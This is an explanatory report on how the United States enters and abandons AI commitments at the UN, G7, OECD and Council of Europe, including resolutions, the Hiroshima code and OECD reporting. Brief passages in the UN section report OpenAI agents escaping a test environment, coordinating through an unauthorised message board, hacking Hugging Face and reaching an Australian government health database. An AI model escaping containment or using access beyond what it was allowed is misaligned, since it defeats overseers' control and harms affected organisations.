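# The United States in AI governance at the UN, G7, OECD and Council of Europe

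## How the United States makes and drops international commitments on AI

Since 2019, governments have agreed on a series of international texts on artificial intelligence (AI), including principles at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a code of conduct for AI developers at the Group of Seven (G7), a resolution of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly and a treaty at the Council of Europe. The United States helped write most of the early ones. Only the treaty can be legally binding, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. Since January 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump has rejected what its officials call global governance of AI. However, the United States remains in the UN, the G7 and the OECD, and most of the texts agreed to by earlier administrations have no exit procedure. How far each text commits the United States depends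 on what kind of promise it was and who can withdraw it.

### The four bodies

The UN has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The UN system also includes specialised agencies with their own memberships and budgets. Two of them do a good deal of work on AI: UNESCO, the educational, scientific and cultural agency, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which develops technical standards. A state can leave an agency and stay in the UN.

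The G7 is a small, informal group made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also attends. The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and it mostly produces statements, which leaders and ministers issue under the country holding that year's presidency. The OECD, based in Paris, has a permanent staff. The United States was a founding member, and the organization now has about forty members, mostly wealthy democracies, which use it to compare policies and agree on common standards.

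The Council of Europe, in Strasbourg, is a human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the European Union. The United States is an observer, so it can send representatives to meetings but cannot vote on the Council's decisions. But the Council lets some non-members negotiate and join its treaties, which is how American officials took part in negotiating the AI treaty.

### Six kinds of commitment

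The table runs roughly from the lightest commitment to the heaviest.

| Commitment | Example on AI | Who in Washington must agree | How a later president can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | G7 summit statements | The president or a delegate | Ignore or disown it |
| General Assembly resolution, which recommends and does not bind | The first resolution on AI, March 2024 | The State Department, which instructs the US mission to the UN | Oppose the next text and stay away from the follow-up |
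| OECD Recommendation | The OECD AI Principles, 2019 | The executive branch, acting with the other OECD members | Stop applying it, or press the other members to revise it |
| Voluntary code for companies | The G7 code of conduct, 2023 | The president endorses it; each company decides whether to follow it | Withdraw the endorsement; companies may carry on |
| Signed treaty | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which the US signed in September 2024 | The president, through an authorised signatory | Never send it to the Senate, or give notice that the US will not join |
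| Ratified treaty | None on AI | The president, after two-thirds of the Senate consents | In practice, give notice under the treaty's own terms |

None of the first four creates a legal duty. They differ politically, in how many states agreed to them and whether anyone monitors them afterwards. An OECD Recommendation with regular monitoring can matter more in practice than a resolution that every country allowed to pass.

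American law makes international commitments on AI easier to leave than to enter. In *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service guide, Mulligan (2023) explains that the executive branch claims the power to make non-binding commitments without asking Congress. If a president can make such a commitment alone, a later president can drop it the same way. Members of Congress have disputed the executive's claim for decades with little success. In 1969 the Senate resolved that a national commitment needs action by both branches, but the resolution had no legal effect. Since September 2023, however, a statute has required the executive branch to report and publish non-binding instruments that are likely to affect foreign policy significantly.

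The table omits executive agreements, which fall between non-binding texts and treaties. They bind the United States under international law, but the president concludes them without the Senate's two-thirds vote, sometimes with the backing of ordinary legislation. When choosing between an executive agreement and a treaty, the State Department considers factors including past practice and the preference of Congress. Mulligan notes that human rights agreements have traditionally gone to the Senate as treaties.

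Ratifying a treaty is the most demanding way for the United States to make an international commitment, but the Constitution has no clause on withdrawing from one. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and Congress and the president shared the power to end treaties through the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, presidents began withdrawing from treaties on their own. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department asserted that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president. Some scholars reject that view, and courts are not bound by it.

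Even a ratified AI treaty would probably last only as long as presidents wanted it to. A president can stop acting on a non-binding text, such as an OECD Recommendation, without giving formal notice, so there may be no record that the United States dropped it. A president can also cancel a withdrawal before it takes effect. Trump gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and President Joe Biden cancelled the notice in January 2021.

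### From spreading rules to selling technology

The Biden administration wanted other countries to adopt American practices on AI. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, Biden told the State Department to lead work on an international framework for managing AI's risks and benefits, and to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made. He also told the Commerce Department to plan how to promote AI standards abroad.

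On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. This ended the order's instruction to officials to build on international texts, but it did not change the texts themselves, because an executive order instructs only American officials.

Three weeks later France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, one of a series of meetings that began in Britain in 2023. About sixty countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The refusal sent a strong diplomatic signal but had almost no legal effect, since the statement ranked lowest in the table and the United States broke no existing commitment by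 declining to sign.

The administration set out its policy towards international bodies in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 group of large economies, the ITU and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, as bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks or development strategies. The plan supports cooperation among like-minded nations but states that too many of these efforts have advocated burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas" at odds with American values, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

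Only the last of those complaints concerns China. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* also concludes that regulation and codes seem to bother the US government more than Chinese influence does. The drafters do not name the codes they object to, but their list includes the G7, whose code of conduct American officials helped negotiate.

The passage directs the State and Commerce Departments to "leverage the U.S. position" in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies and argue there for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It does not call for leaving the OECD or disowning its principles. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of staff comments on the plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, researcher Michael Depp called the position less a policy shift than "a rhetorical doubling down" on existing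 scepticism. He pointed out that the United States had itself proposed vague codes, including one on military AI.

Depp's reading fits the July 2025 text better than it fits what followed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, became the policy's main spokesman abroad. In a speech to Asia-Pacific governments that August, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025), he presented AI as a tool of "bilateral diplomacy" and offered packages of American chips, cloud services and models. He told the governments they could follow Europe's "model of fear and overregulation" or make a deal.

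The wording was harder at the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), adding that the administration had already said so many times. He singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting, as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". The speech also came with new AI programmes at American development and export lenders, a scheme to integrate partner countries' companies with American technology, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers to countries importing American AI.

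The administration has since begun to propose its own texts. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of partner countries and urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States also remains engaged in the G20, where it opposes new institutions to govern AI. Ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to establish AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

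### The organisations the United States is leaving

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists them all. The list does not include the OECD, the ITU or the two new UN bodies for AI, the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel.

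The list includes several UN bodies that do some work on AI. The UN Conference on Trade and Development publishes research on AI and poorer economies, the UN University studies AI governance, and the UN System Chief Executives Board coordinates the work of UN agencies, including on AI. These bodies do research, training and coordination, and none of them negotiates AI rules among states. The list also includes the Freedom Online Coalition, a non-UN group of governments that has issued joint statements on AI and human rights.

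The Venice Commission, which advises states on constitutional law, is the only Council of Europe body listed for US withdrawal. A different committee negotiated the Framework Convention, so leaving the Venice Commission does not affect the country's observer seat in Strasbourg or its signature on the treaty.

"Withdrawal" also has a limited meaning for the UN entries. Many are departments or programmes that a state does not join separately, and Trump's memorandum defined withdrawal from them as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), a legal commentary published three days after the memorandum, found the symbolism clear but the practical impact harder to measure, because the administration had already been disengaging from some of the bodies. A body's absence from the list is weak reassurance, because Trump also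 wrote in the memorandum that the review of further findings "remains ongoing".

UNESCO is missing from the January list because the United States was already withdrawing from it. The State Department announced the withdrawal in July 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025), about two years after the country rejoined under Biden. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, and the United States remains a full member until then, according to the department's statement as republished by Scoop. The department's stated reasons, none of which concern AI, were UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its outsized focus on the UN's development goals, and its admission of Palestine as a member state. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, regretted the decision (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025).

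UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, during an earlier American absence, and the agency helps governments apply it. Because it is leaving UNESCO, the United States will have no vote on that work from January 2027. Leaving does not affect its membership of the UN or the ITU.

### The administration's reasons and the reply

Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the January withdrawals in general terms, saying that international organisations had grown into "a sprawling architecture of global governance, often dominated by progressive ideology" (quoted in Manual RedEye's *Live updates how does Trump's executive orders affect youth*). Kratsios made an argument specific to AI in New Delhi. He said that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are either purely symbolic or take away a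 country's self-determination. He also argued that a focus on speculative risk entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyrannical use of the technology more likely. As a warning, he cited nuclear power, which he described as a source of abundance that went unused for decades because of fear.

In the same speech, Kratsios also backed some regulation, namely rules for particular sectors and uses and a national framework to protect children and workers.

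Supporters of international rules answer that some of AI's dangers cross borders. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which convenes officials and researchers, told Axios that global governance should come faster and "with full U.S. support". Supporters also worry that other governments will write rules anyway. American companies would then face differing foreign requirements, and the United States might have no part in the arrangements for responding to a serious AI incident.

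Critics also question what the United States offers instead. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) observes that governments worried about their sovereignty may prefer openly released Chinese models to a contract with an American provider. Kratsios answers that American companies can build infrastructure that the buyer then owns. How much buyers believe this will depend partly on matters outside AI, and CNAS researchers cited American trade policy as a reason allies might doubt it.

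The administration is also working against its own aim of countering Chinese influence inside international bodies, which requires allies there. By September 2026, Trump's position contrasted even with Xi Jinping's, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

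The two sides disagree less about whether AI's risks cross borders than the speeches suggest. The Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, warns that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and biological weapons. It calls for allies to adopt American export controls on chips and describes international adoption of safeguards against engineered pathogens as essential. The administration will therefore accept common rules when it has designed them and can agree on them with partners it chooses. It objects to rules that a wider membership writes and that might apply to American developers.

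## Passing and opposing AI resolutions at the United Nations

In March 2024 the United States was the lead sponsor of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which no member opposed. In February 2026 it voted against the appointment of a UN panel of AI scientists, and only Paraguay voted the same way. This broke no UN rule, because supporting one Assembly resolution does not oblige a government to support later ones.

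### How the Assembly makes a text

One government or a small group of governments drafts a resolution and circulates it. Diplomats from other countries then review the wording in informal consultations, which can take months, and the sponsor decides which changes to accept. Other states can co-sponsor the draft until it is adopted. The General Assembly president asks whether members wish to adopt the draft, and it passes without a vote if no state requests one. Any state can request a recorded vote, in which case the UN publishes how each country voted. A state that objects only to particular paragraphs can let the text pass and read out a statement rejecting them.

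A sponsor who wants to avoid a vote has to satisfy the least willing governments, usually by softening the draft. This makes consensus hard to interpret, since some governments join because they like the text and others because they think it is too weak to be worth opposing. Co-sponsorship and recorded votes are better evidence of what a government wants.

Four Assembly decisions on civilian AI trace the American change of course:

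| Date | Decision | How it passed | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Without a vote | Led it |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries | Without a vote | Supported it |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Without a vote | Let it pass |
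| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | 117 to 2 | Voted against |

### The American resolution

More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the first resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), and the whole UN membership accepted it. American negotiators included the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which came from Biden's executive order of the previous October, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law.

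In the resolution, the Assembly calls on states to help developing countries get connected and use AI through training, partnerships, funding and technology transfer. It also encourages states to adopt their own regulatory approaches, find and reduce a system's risks before deployment, protect people from discrimination and misuse, and help workers whom AI displaces. It declares that states must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle.

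The Sustainable Development Goals connect the resolution's two parts. UN members adopted these 17 broad aims, on matters such as poverty, health, education and climate, in 2015 as part of the 2030 Agenda. The resolution's premise is that trustworthy AI would speed progress towards the goals and that badly designed or malicious AI could slow it. The legal note treats this link between AI and the goals, together with the breadth of support, as the main advance on earlier international texts. The link also gave poorer countries a reason to accept American wording on safety.

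The resolution applies only to non-military AI. The United States was seeking support for its own declaration on military uses, and 54 countries had backed it by the time of the legal note. Later, in December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that South Korea and the Netherlands had introduced.

A state that ignores the resolution faces no inspection or penalty. According to the legal note, the resolution creates no rules, starts no work on a binding agreement and proposes no form of international governance. The Biden administration argued that agreement among all members was still valuable. Vice President Kamala Harris called the adoption "a historic step toward establishing clear international norms", and Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, said members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us".

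Both descriptions were generous for a text of this kind. A norm lasts only if governments keep invoking it, and the resolution set up no body or meeting to make them do so. But a stronger draft would probably have lost some co-sponsors, and the rest could not then have claimed to speak for everyone.

### The Chinese resolution

On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, also without a vote. More than 140 states co-sponsored it. The United States joined the consensus, but whether it also co-sponsored the resolution is less clear. The legal note describes the text as "sponsored by China and supported by the United States", which could mean either. Supporting a rival's draft was a real concession in 2024, but the United States would have publicly backed the draft only if it had co-sponsored it.

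The Chinese resolution is narrower than the American one, which pairs access to AI with a long list of safeguards. The Chinese text is mostly about access: infrastructure, skills, shared knowledge and help for developing countries. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Beijing can cite this agreed UN language when it complains about US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, although the resolution does not oblige the United States to sell chips to anyone.

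China also gained standing with poorer countries. In the Security Council in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister called the Chinese resolution a landmark, and China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, listed it among his country's achievements and promised 200 capacity-building programmes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The United States gained less, though the Chinese resolution repeated the American wording on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Each government had accepted the other's resolution within four months and gave up almost nothing by doing so.

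### From sponsor to opponent

At the end of 2024, American diplomats were still presenting themselves as leaders on AI. That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken was to chair a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations announced as a signature event of the American Council presidency. At the meeting, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance and cited the first Assembly resolution (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

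The United States first broke with its earlier position over development rather than AI. In March 2025 Edward Heartney, a US delegate, told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda and the Sustainable Development Goals, which he described as a programme of soft global governance at odds with American sovereignty. The United States had now disowned the goals that resolution 78/265 was written to serve, but the resolution still stands as an American initiative because a state cannot withdraw from a resolution once it is adopted.

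In September 2024, while Biden was in office, world leaders agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the two would work, and the General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, in August 2025. By then the Trump administration had listed the UN, in its AI Action Plan, among the bodies whose work on AI worried it. The resolution gave the administration an early chance to object, and the United States could have forced a vote on its own, but it did not.

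Four weeks later, on 24 September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. The UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, reports that he rejected centralized control "in global governance of AI", while the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* has "and global governance". The second wording would mean that he objected to all international governance of AI, not just one form of it. He rejected global governance outright in a speech in New Delhi five months later, which made clear that the administration meant the broader objection.

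Kratsios also warned that over-regulation could lead to tyranny, a warning he repeated in New Delhi. He described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and so-called existential risk as ideological fixations that obstruct progress.

Few others in the chamber shared his view of the UN's role. China, France and Russia all welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia's delegate did object to the Security Council taking up AI, because the Council has only 15 members and, in Russia's view, too many Western ones. Russia argued that AI belonged in UN bodies where every country could take part, which were the bodies the United States was rejecting.

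The recorded vote came in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, while its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The US delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Of the four decisions, this one is the clearest evidence of American policy, because the United States had to choose a side and opposed the Panel almost alone. Its opposition had no practical effect, since the Panel went ahead.

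The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. The American position there is harder to judge than in the February vote, because the meeting produced no text for states to accept or refuse. Instead, the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary under their own names in September. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies child protection as the summary's strongest theme. Child protection is also one of the few areas where Kratsios has called for regulation at home.

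Trump made the argument himself at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He called AI "super intelligence" and said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, as Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in", while watching it closely. He also mocked those who warn of catastrophe, saying the people who had warned about global warming now claimed AI would kill everyone, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

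Other member states had become far more interested in AI. Speakers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Before the session, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China supported the call.

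The next day France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Kratsios replied that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International reported in *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for all humanity.

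The heads of two leading American AI companies disagreed with their own government in the same meeting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI told members that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The companies also have an interest here, because a few well-funded companies can most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements, as Roytburg points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

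### Whether the UN could control AI

The General Assembly gave neither of its new bodies the power to make rules, inspect developers or punish violations. Central control of AI would require at least one of these powers.

The Scientific Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so Americans can sit on it regardless of their government's position. They assess existing research and publish an annual report, which resolution 79/325 requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write shorter briefs, such as the Panel's September 2026 account of how the OpenAI agents had escaped and coordinated their attack through an unauthorised message board. The Panel had no authority to order OpenAI to change anything.

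The Global Dialogue is a yearly two-day meeting where governments, companies and civil society groups compare approaches. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, responded to Kratsios in 2025 by saying that regulation stays with sovereign jurisdictions, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News story. The two bodies do leave regulation to those jurisdictions.

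The Security Council is the one part of the UN that could impose rules on American developers, because its decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States is one of its five permanent members and can veto any such decision.

The administration's argument is stronger if it is about where these bodies may lead. Guterres wants more than reports and meetings. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that countries must use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of verifying risks, and to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is meant to go further than the first, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority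 areas.

However, none of those steps would create control by itself. Governments would have to negotiate a new agreement, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Other countries are more likely to influence American companies through their own laws, which they could base on the Panel's findings. American opposition at the UN does little to prevent that. The Center on International Cooperation's worry is closer to the opposite of Kratsios's. It is concerned that the Dialogue, because it includes every country, may struggle to agree on more than the least ambitious countries will accept.

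China has its own reasons for preferring the UN. In the November debate, Fu Cong urged members to support it as the "main channel" for governing technology and warned against stretching the concept of national security and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). American chip controls are the barriers that hurt China most. Beijing can expect sympathy on that point at the UN, where each country has one vote and many also want easier access to advanced technology.

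### What Washington offers instead

The administration's main alternative is Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips. The Declaration on AI Opportunity of June 2026, a political statement of a shared attitude towards AI, came out of this group. It differs from an Assembly resolution more in who takes part than in legal weight. The partners are countries that the United States wants in its supply chain, and China is not among them.

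The July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims for worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. So the administration wants American ways of governing AI to spread abroad, but it prefers to spread them through trade contracts and partnerships than through UN votes, where it is one of 193 members.

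China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI. A government in Africa or South Asia can therefore choose between two competing offers, or take something from both, and still attend the Dialogue.

The United States has also begun talking to China directly about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the week of Trump's speech, and China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly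 where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi, appearing with Trump that day, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

Two weeks later, the Center on International Cooperation referred to a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Bessent, however, described a proposal, which commits neither side to report anything. Still, the proposal shows that the administration accepts at least one argument it has rejected at the UN, namely that an AI failure in one country can become a security problem for another.

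The notification channel would cover only the United States and China, though. While the Security Council was meeting on 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached a database of health statistics. The channel would not have required either government to tell Australia.

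## Agreeing voluntary rules at the OECD and G7, and checking them

In May 2026, three months after voting against the UN's Scientific Panel, the United States joined the rest of the G7 in praising a system through which AI developers report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. American officials had helped write the code and the OECD principles behind it, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had criticised such codes in July 2025.

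### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as a Recommendation, which no member can be outvoted on. Five of the ten points apply to anyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should be able to understand when they are dealing with AI and challenge its results.
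- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- The organisations and people behind a system should be accountable for how it works.

The other five are recommendations that governments invest in research, build up the data and computing that AI needs, make policies that work across borders, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

The first Trump administration supported all ten of the OECD's AI Principles. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, went to Paris to welcome them. A month later, Trump and the other G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. The Principles leave each government to apply them through its own laws, so supporting them is compatible with Kratsios's later rejection of global governance.

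The 2024 revision fits less well with current US policy. OECD members added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They also added references to environmental sustainability and to misinformation that AI amplifies. In the Action Plan, the Trump administration ordered officials to delete references to misinformation and climate change from the US government's guide to AI risk. The United States still adheres to the OECD text and would need the other members' agreement to change it.

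The Principles have had their greatest legal effect through their definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by humans. Congress put nearly the same words into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI uses that Act's definition.

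In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to cover systems that generate content and systems whose objectives are implicit rather than explicit. Under the new definition, an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce its outputs. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention both use nearly the same wording, so American companies selling AI in Europe face the OECD's definition as part of binding law.

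### From White House promises to a G7 code

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, mainly in response to generative AI. On 21 July, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The Biden administration said it wanted the commitments to complement Japan's work in the G7. Officials negotiated a code of conduct over the following months, and the leaders published it on 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI.

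The code contains 11 actions for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Most have a counterpart in the White House commitments:

| Purpose | Actions in the G7 code | What US companies had promised in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | Assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life (1); deal with flaws and misuse after release (2) | Internal and external testing; incentives for outsiders to report flaws |
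| Security | Protect systems against intruders and insiders (6) | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Openness | Report capabilities and limits (3); share information on incidents (4); publish risk policies (5); help users identify AI-generated content (7) | Similar promises, except on publishing risk policies |
| Research and public benefit | Study and reduce risks (8); work on global problems such as climate and health (9) | Similar promises |
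| Standards and data | Support international technical standards (10); protect personal data and intellectual property (11) | No separate commitment |

The wording of the G7 code and the companies' commitments is almost identical in places. Both ask developers to publish a system's capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The code also includes three of the dangers the companies had promised to test for: cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and help with biological weapons. The G7 went further on risk management, which it asks for at every stage of a system's life, and on labelling. The companies had promised ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, while the code covers AI-generated content in general, where labelling is technically feasible.

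The leading American developers had therefore already promised most of what the G7 asked. This makes it hard to present the code as a foreign restraint on American industry, though its actions on personal data and intellectual property added to what the companies had accepted at home.

### How a developer reports

At first, the code had no system for checking who followed it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, in the third week of Trump's second term, and replaced it with a simpler version 2.0 in May 2026.

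Under version 2.0, reporting works as follows:

1. The organisation commits to the code and identifies its role as a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, meaning a user of other companies' systems. OECD (2026) explains that this lets each organisation focus on the questions relevant to it.
2. Staff complete an online questionnaire in seven sections, running from risk identification to AI's benefits for society. They leave out confidential information. The OECD estimated that version 1, which relied mainly on open-ended questions, took three to four hours.
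3. The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
4. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work.
5. The OECD publishes the whole report and lists the organisation on its website.
6. The organisation reports again within 12 months. If it does not, the OECD may remove it from the list.

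Much of the work of preparing a report is gathering what the company has already written. *HAIP Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2026), a guide for reporting companies, includes a worksheet that staff can fill in from existing documents.

Readers can check whether and when a company answered, open the documents it cites and compare its answers with those of other companies. The report does not show whether the company ran the tests it describes or how well its safeguards work. OECD staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

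Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under version 1 in April 2025, shows how little a complete report can contain. The questionnaire had 39 lettered questions, and Anthropic referred readers to its own website, the Transparency Hub, in 36 of its answers. When asked in one question how it protects its model weights, how often it reviews its security and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, Anthropic answered by naming two sections of the hub.

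Some answers are more useful. Anthropic stated that it publishes the results of its safety evaluations, and a reader can check this against the technical report it cited for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. It also stated that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Because Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, the filed report is a poor record of what the company was promising in April 2025.

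Anthropic also answered a question in the questionnaire about how it supports the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which the US government had denounced a month earlier.

### Who reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 25 participating organisations by 1 May 2026. When version 2.0 launched later that month, the ministry counted 57 that had pledged to use it. By 2 October, 31 organisations had published reports under the new version, according to ministry figures cited by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). At least 26 of those that pledged had not published a report under version 2.0 a month after the OECD's cut-off for its next review.

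Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce reported in the first round, according to OECD (2025). Amazon pledged to take part in that round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce have pledged to take part in version 2.0. Anthropic is not on the May 2026 pledge list, but a company can report without pledging.

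The most conspicuous absences are Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which are neither on the pledge list nor among the first-round participants that the OECD names. Meta had already accepted much of the code's content by making the White House commitments in 2023. The framework has no penalty for developers that stay out.

The growth in numbers is little help in judging the risks of the most powerful AI systems. The OECD designed version 2.0 to attract small and medium-sized businesses, and the pledge list includes a school and a Paris transport operator. For judging those risks, it matters much more whether a few large developers report, and how fully.

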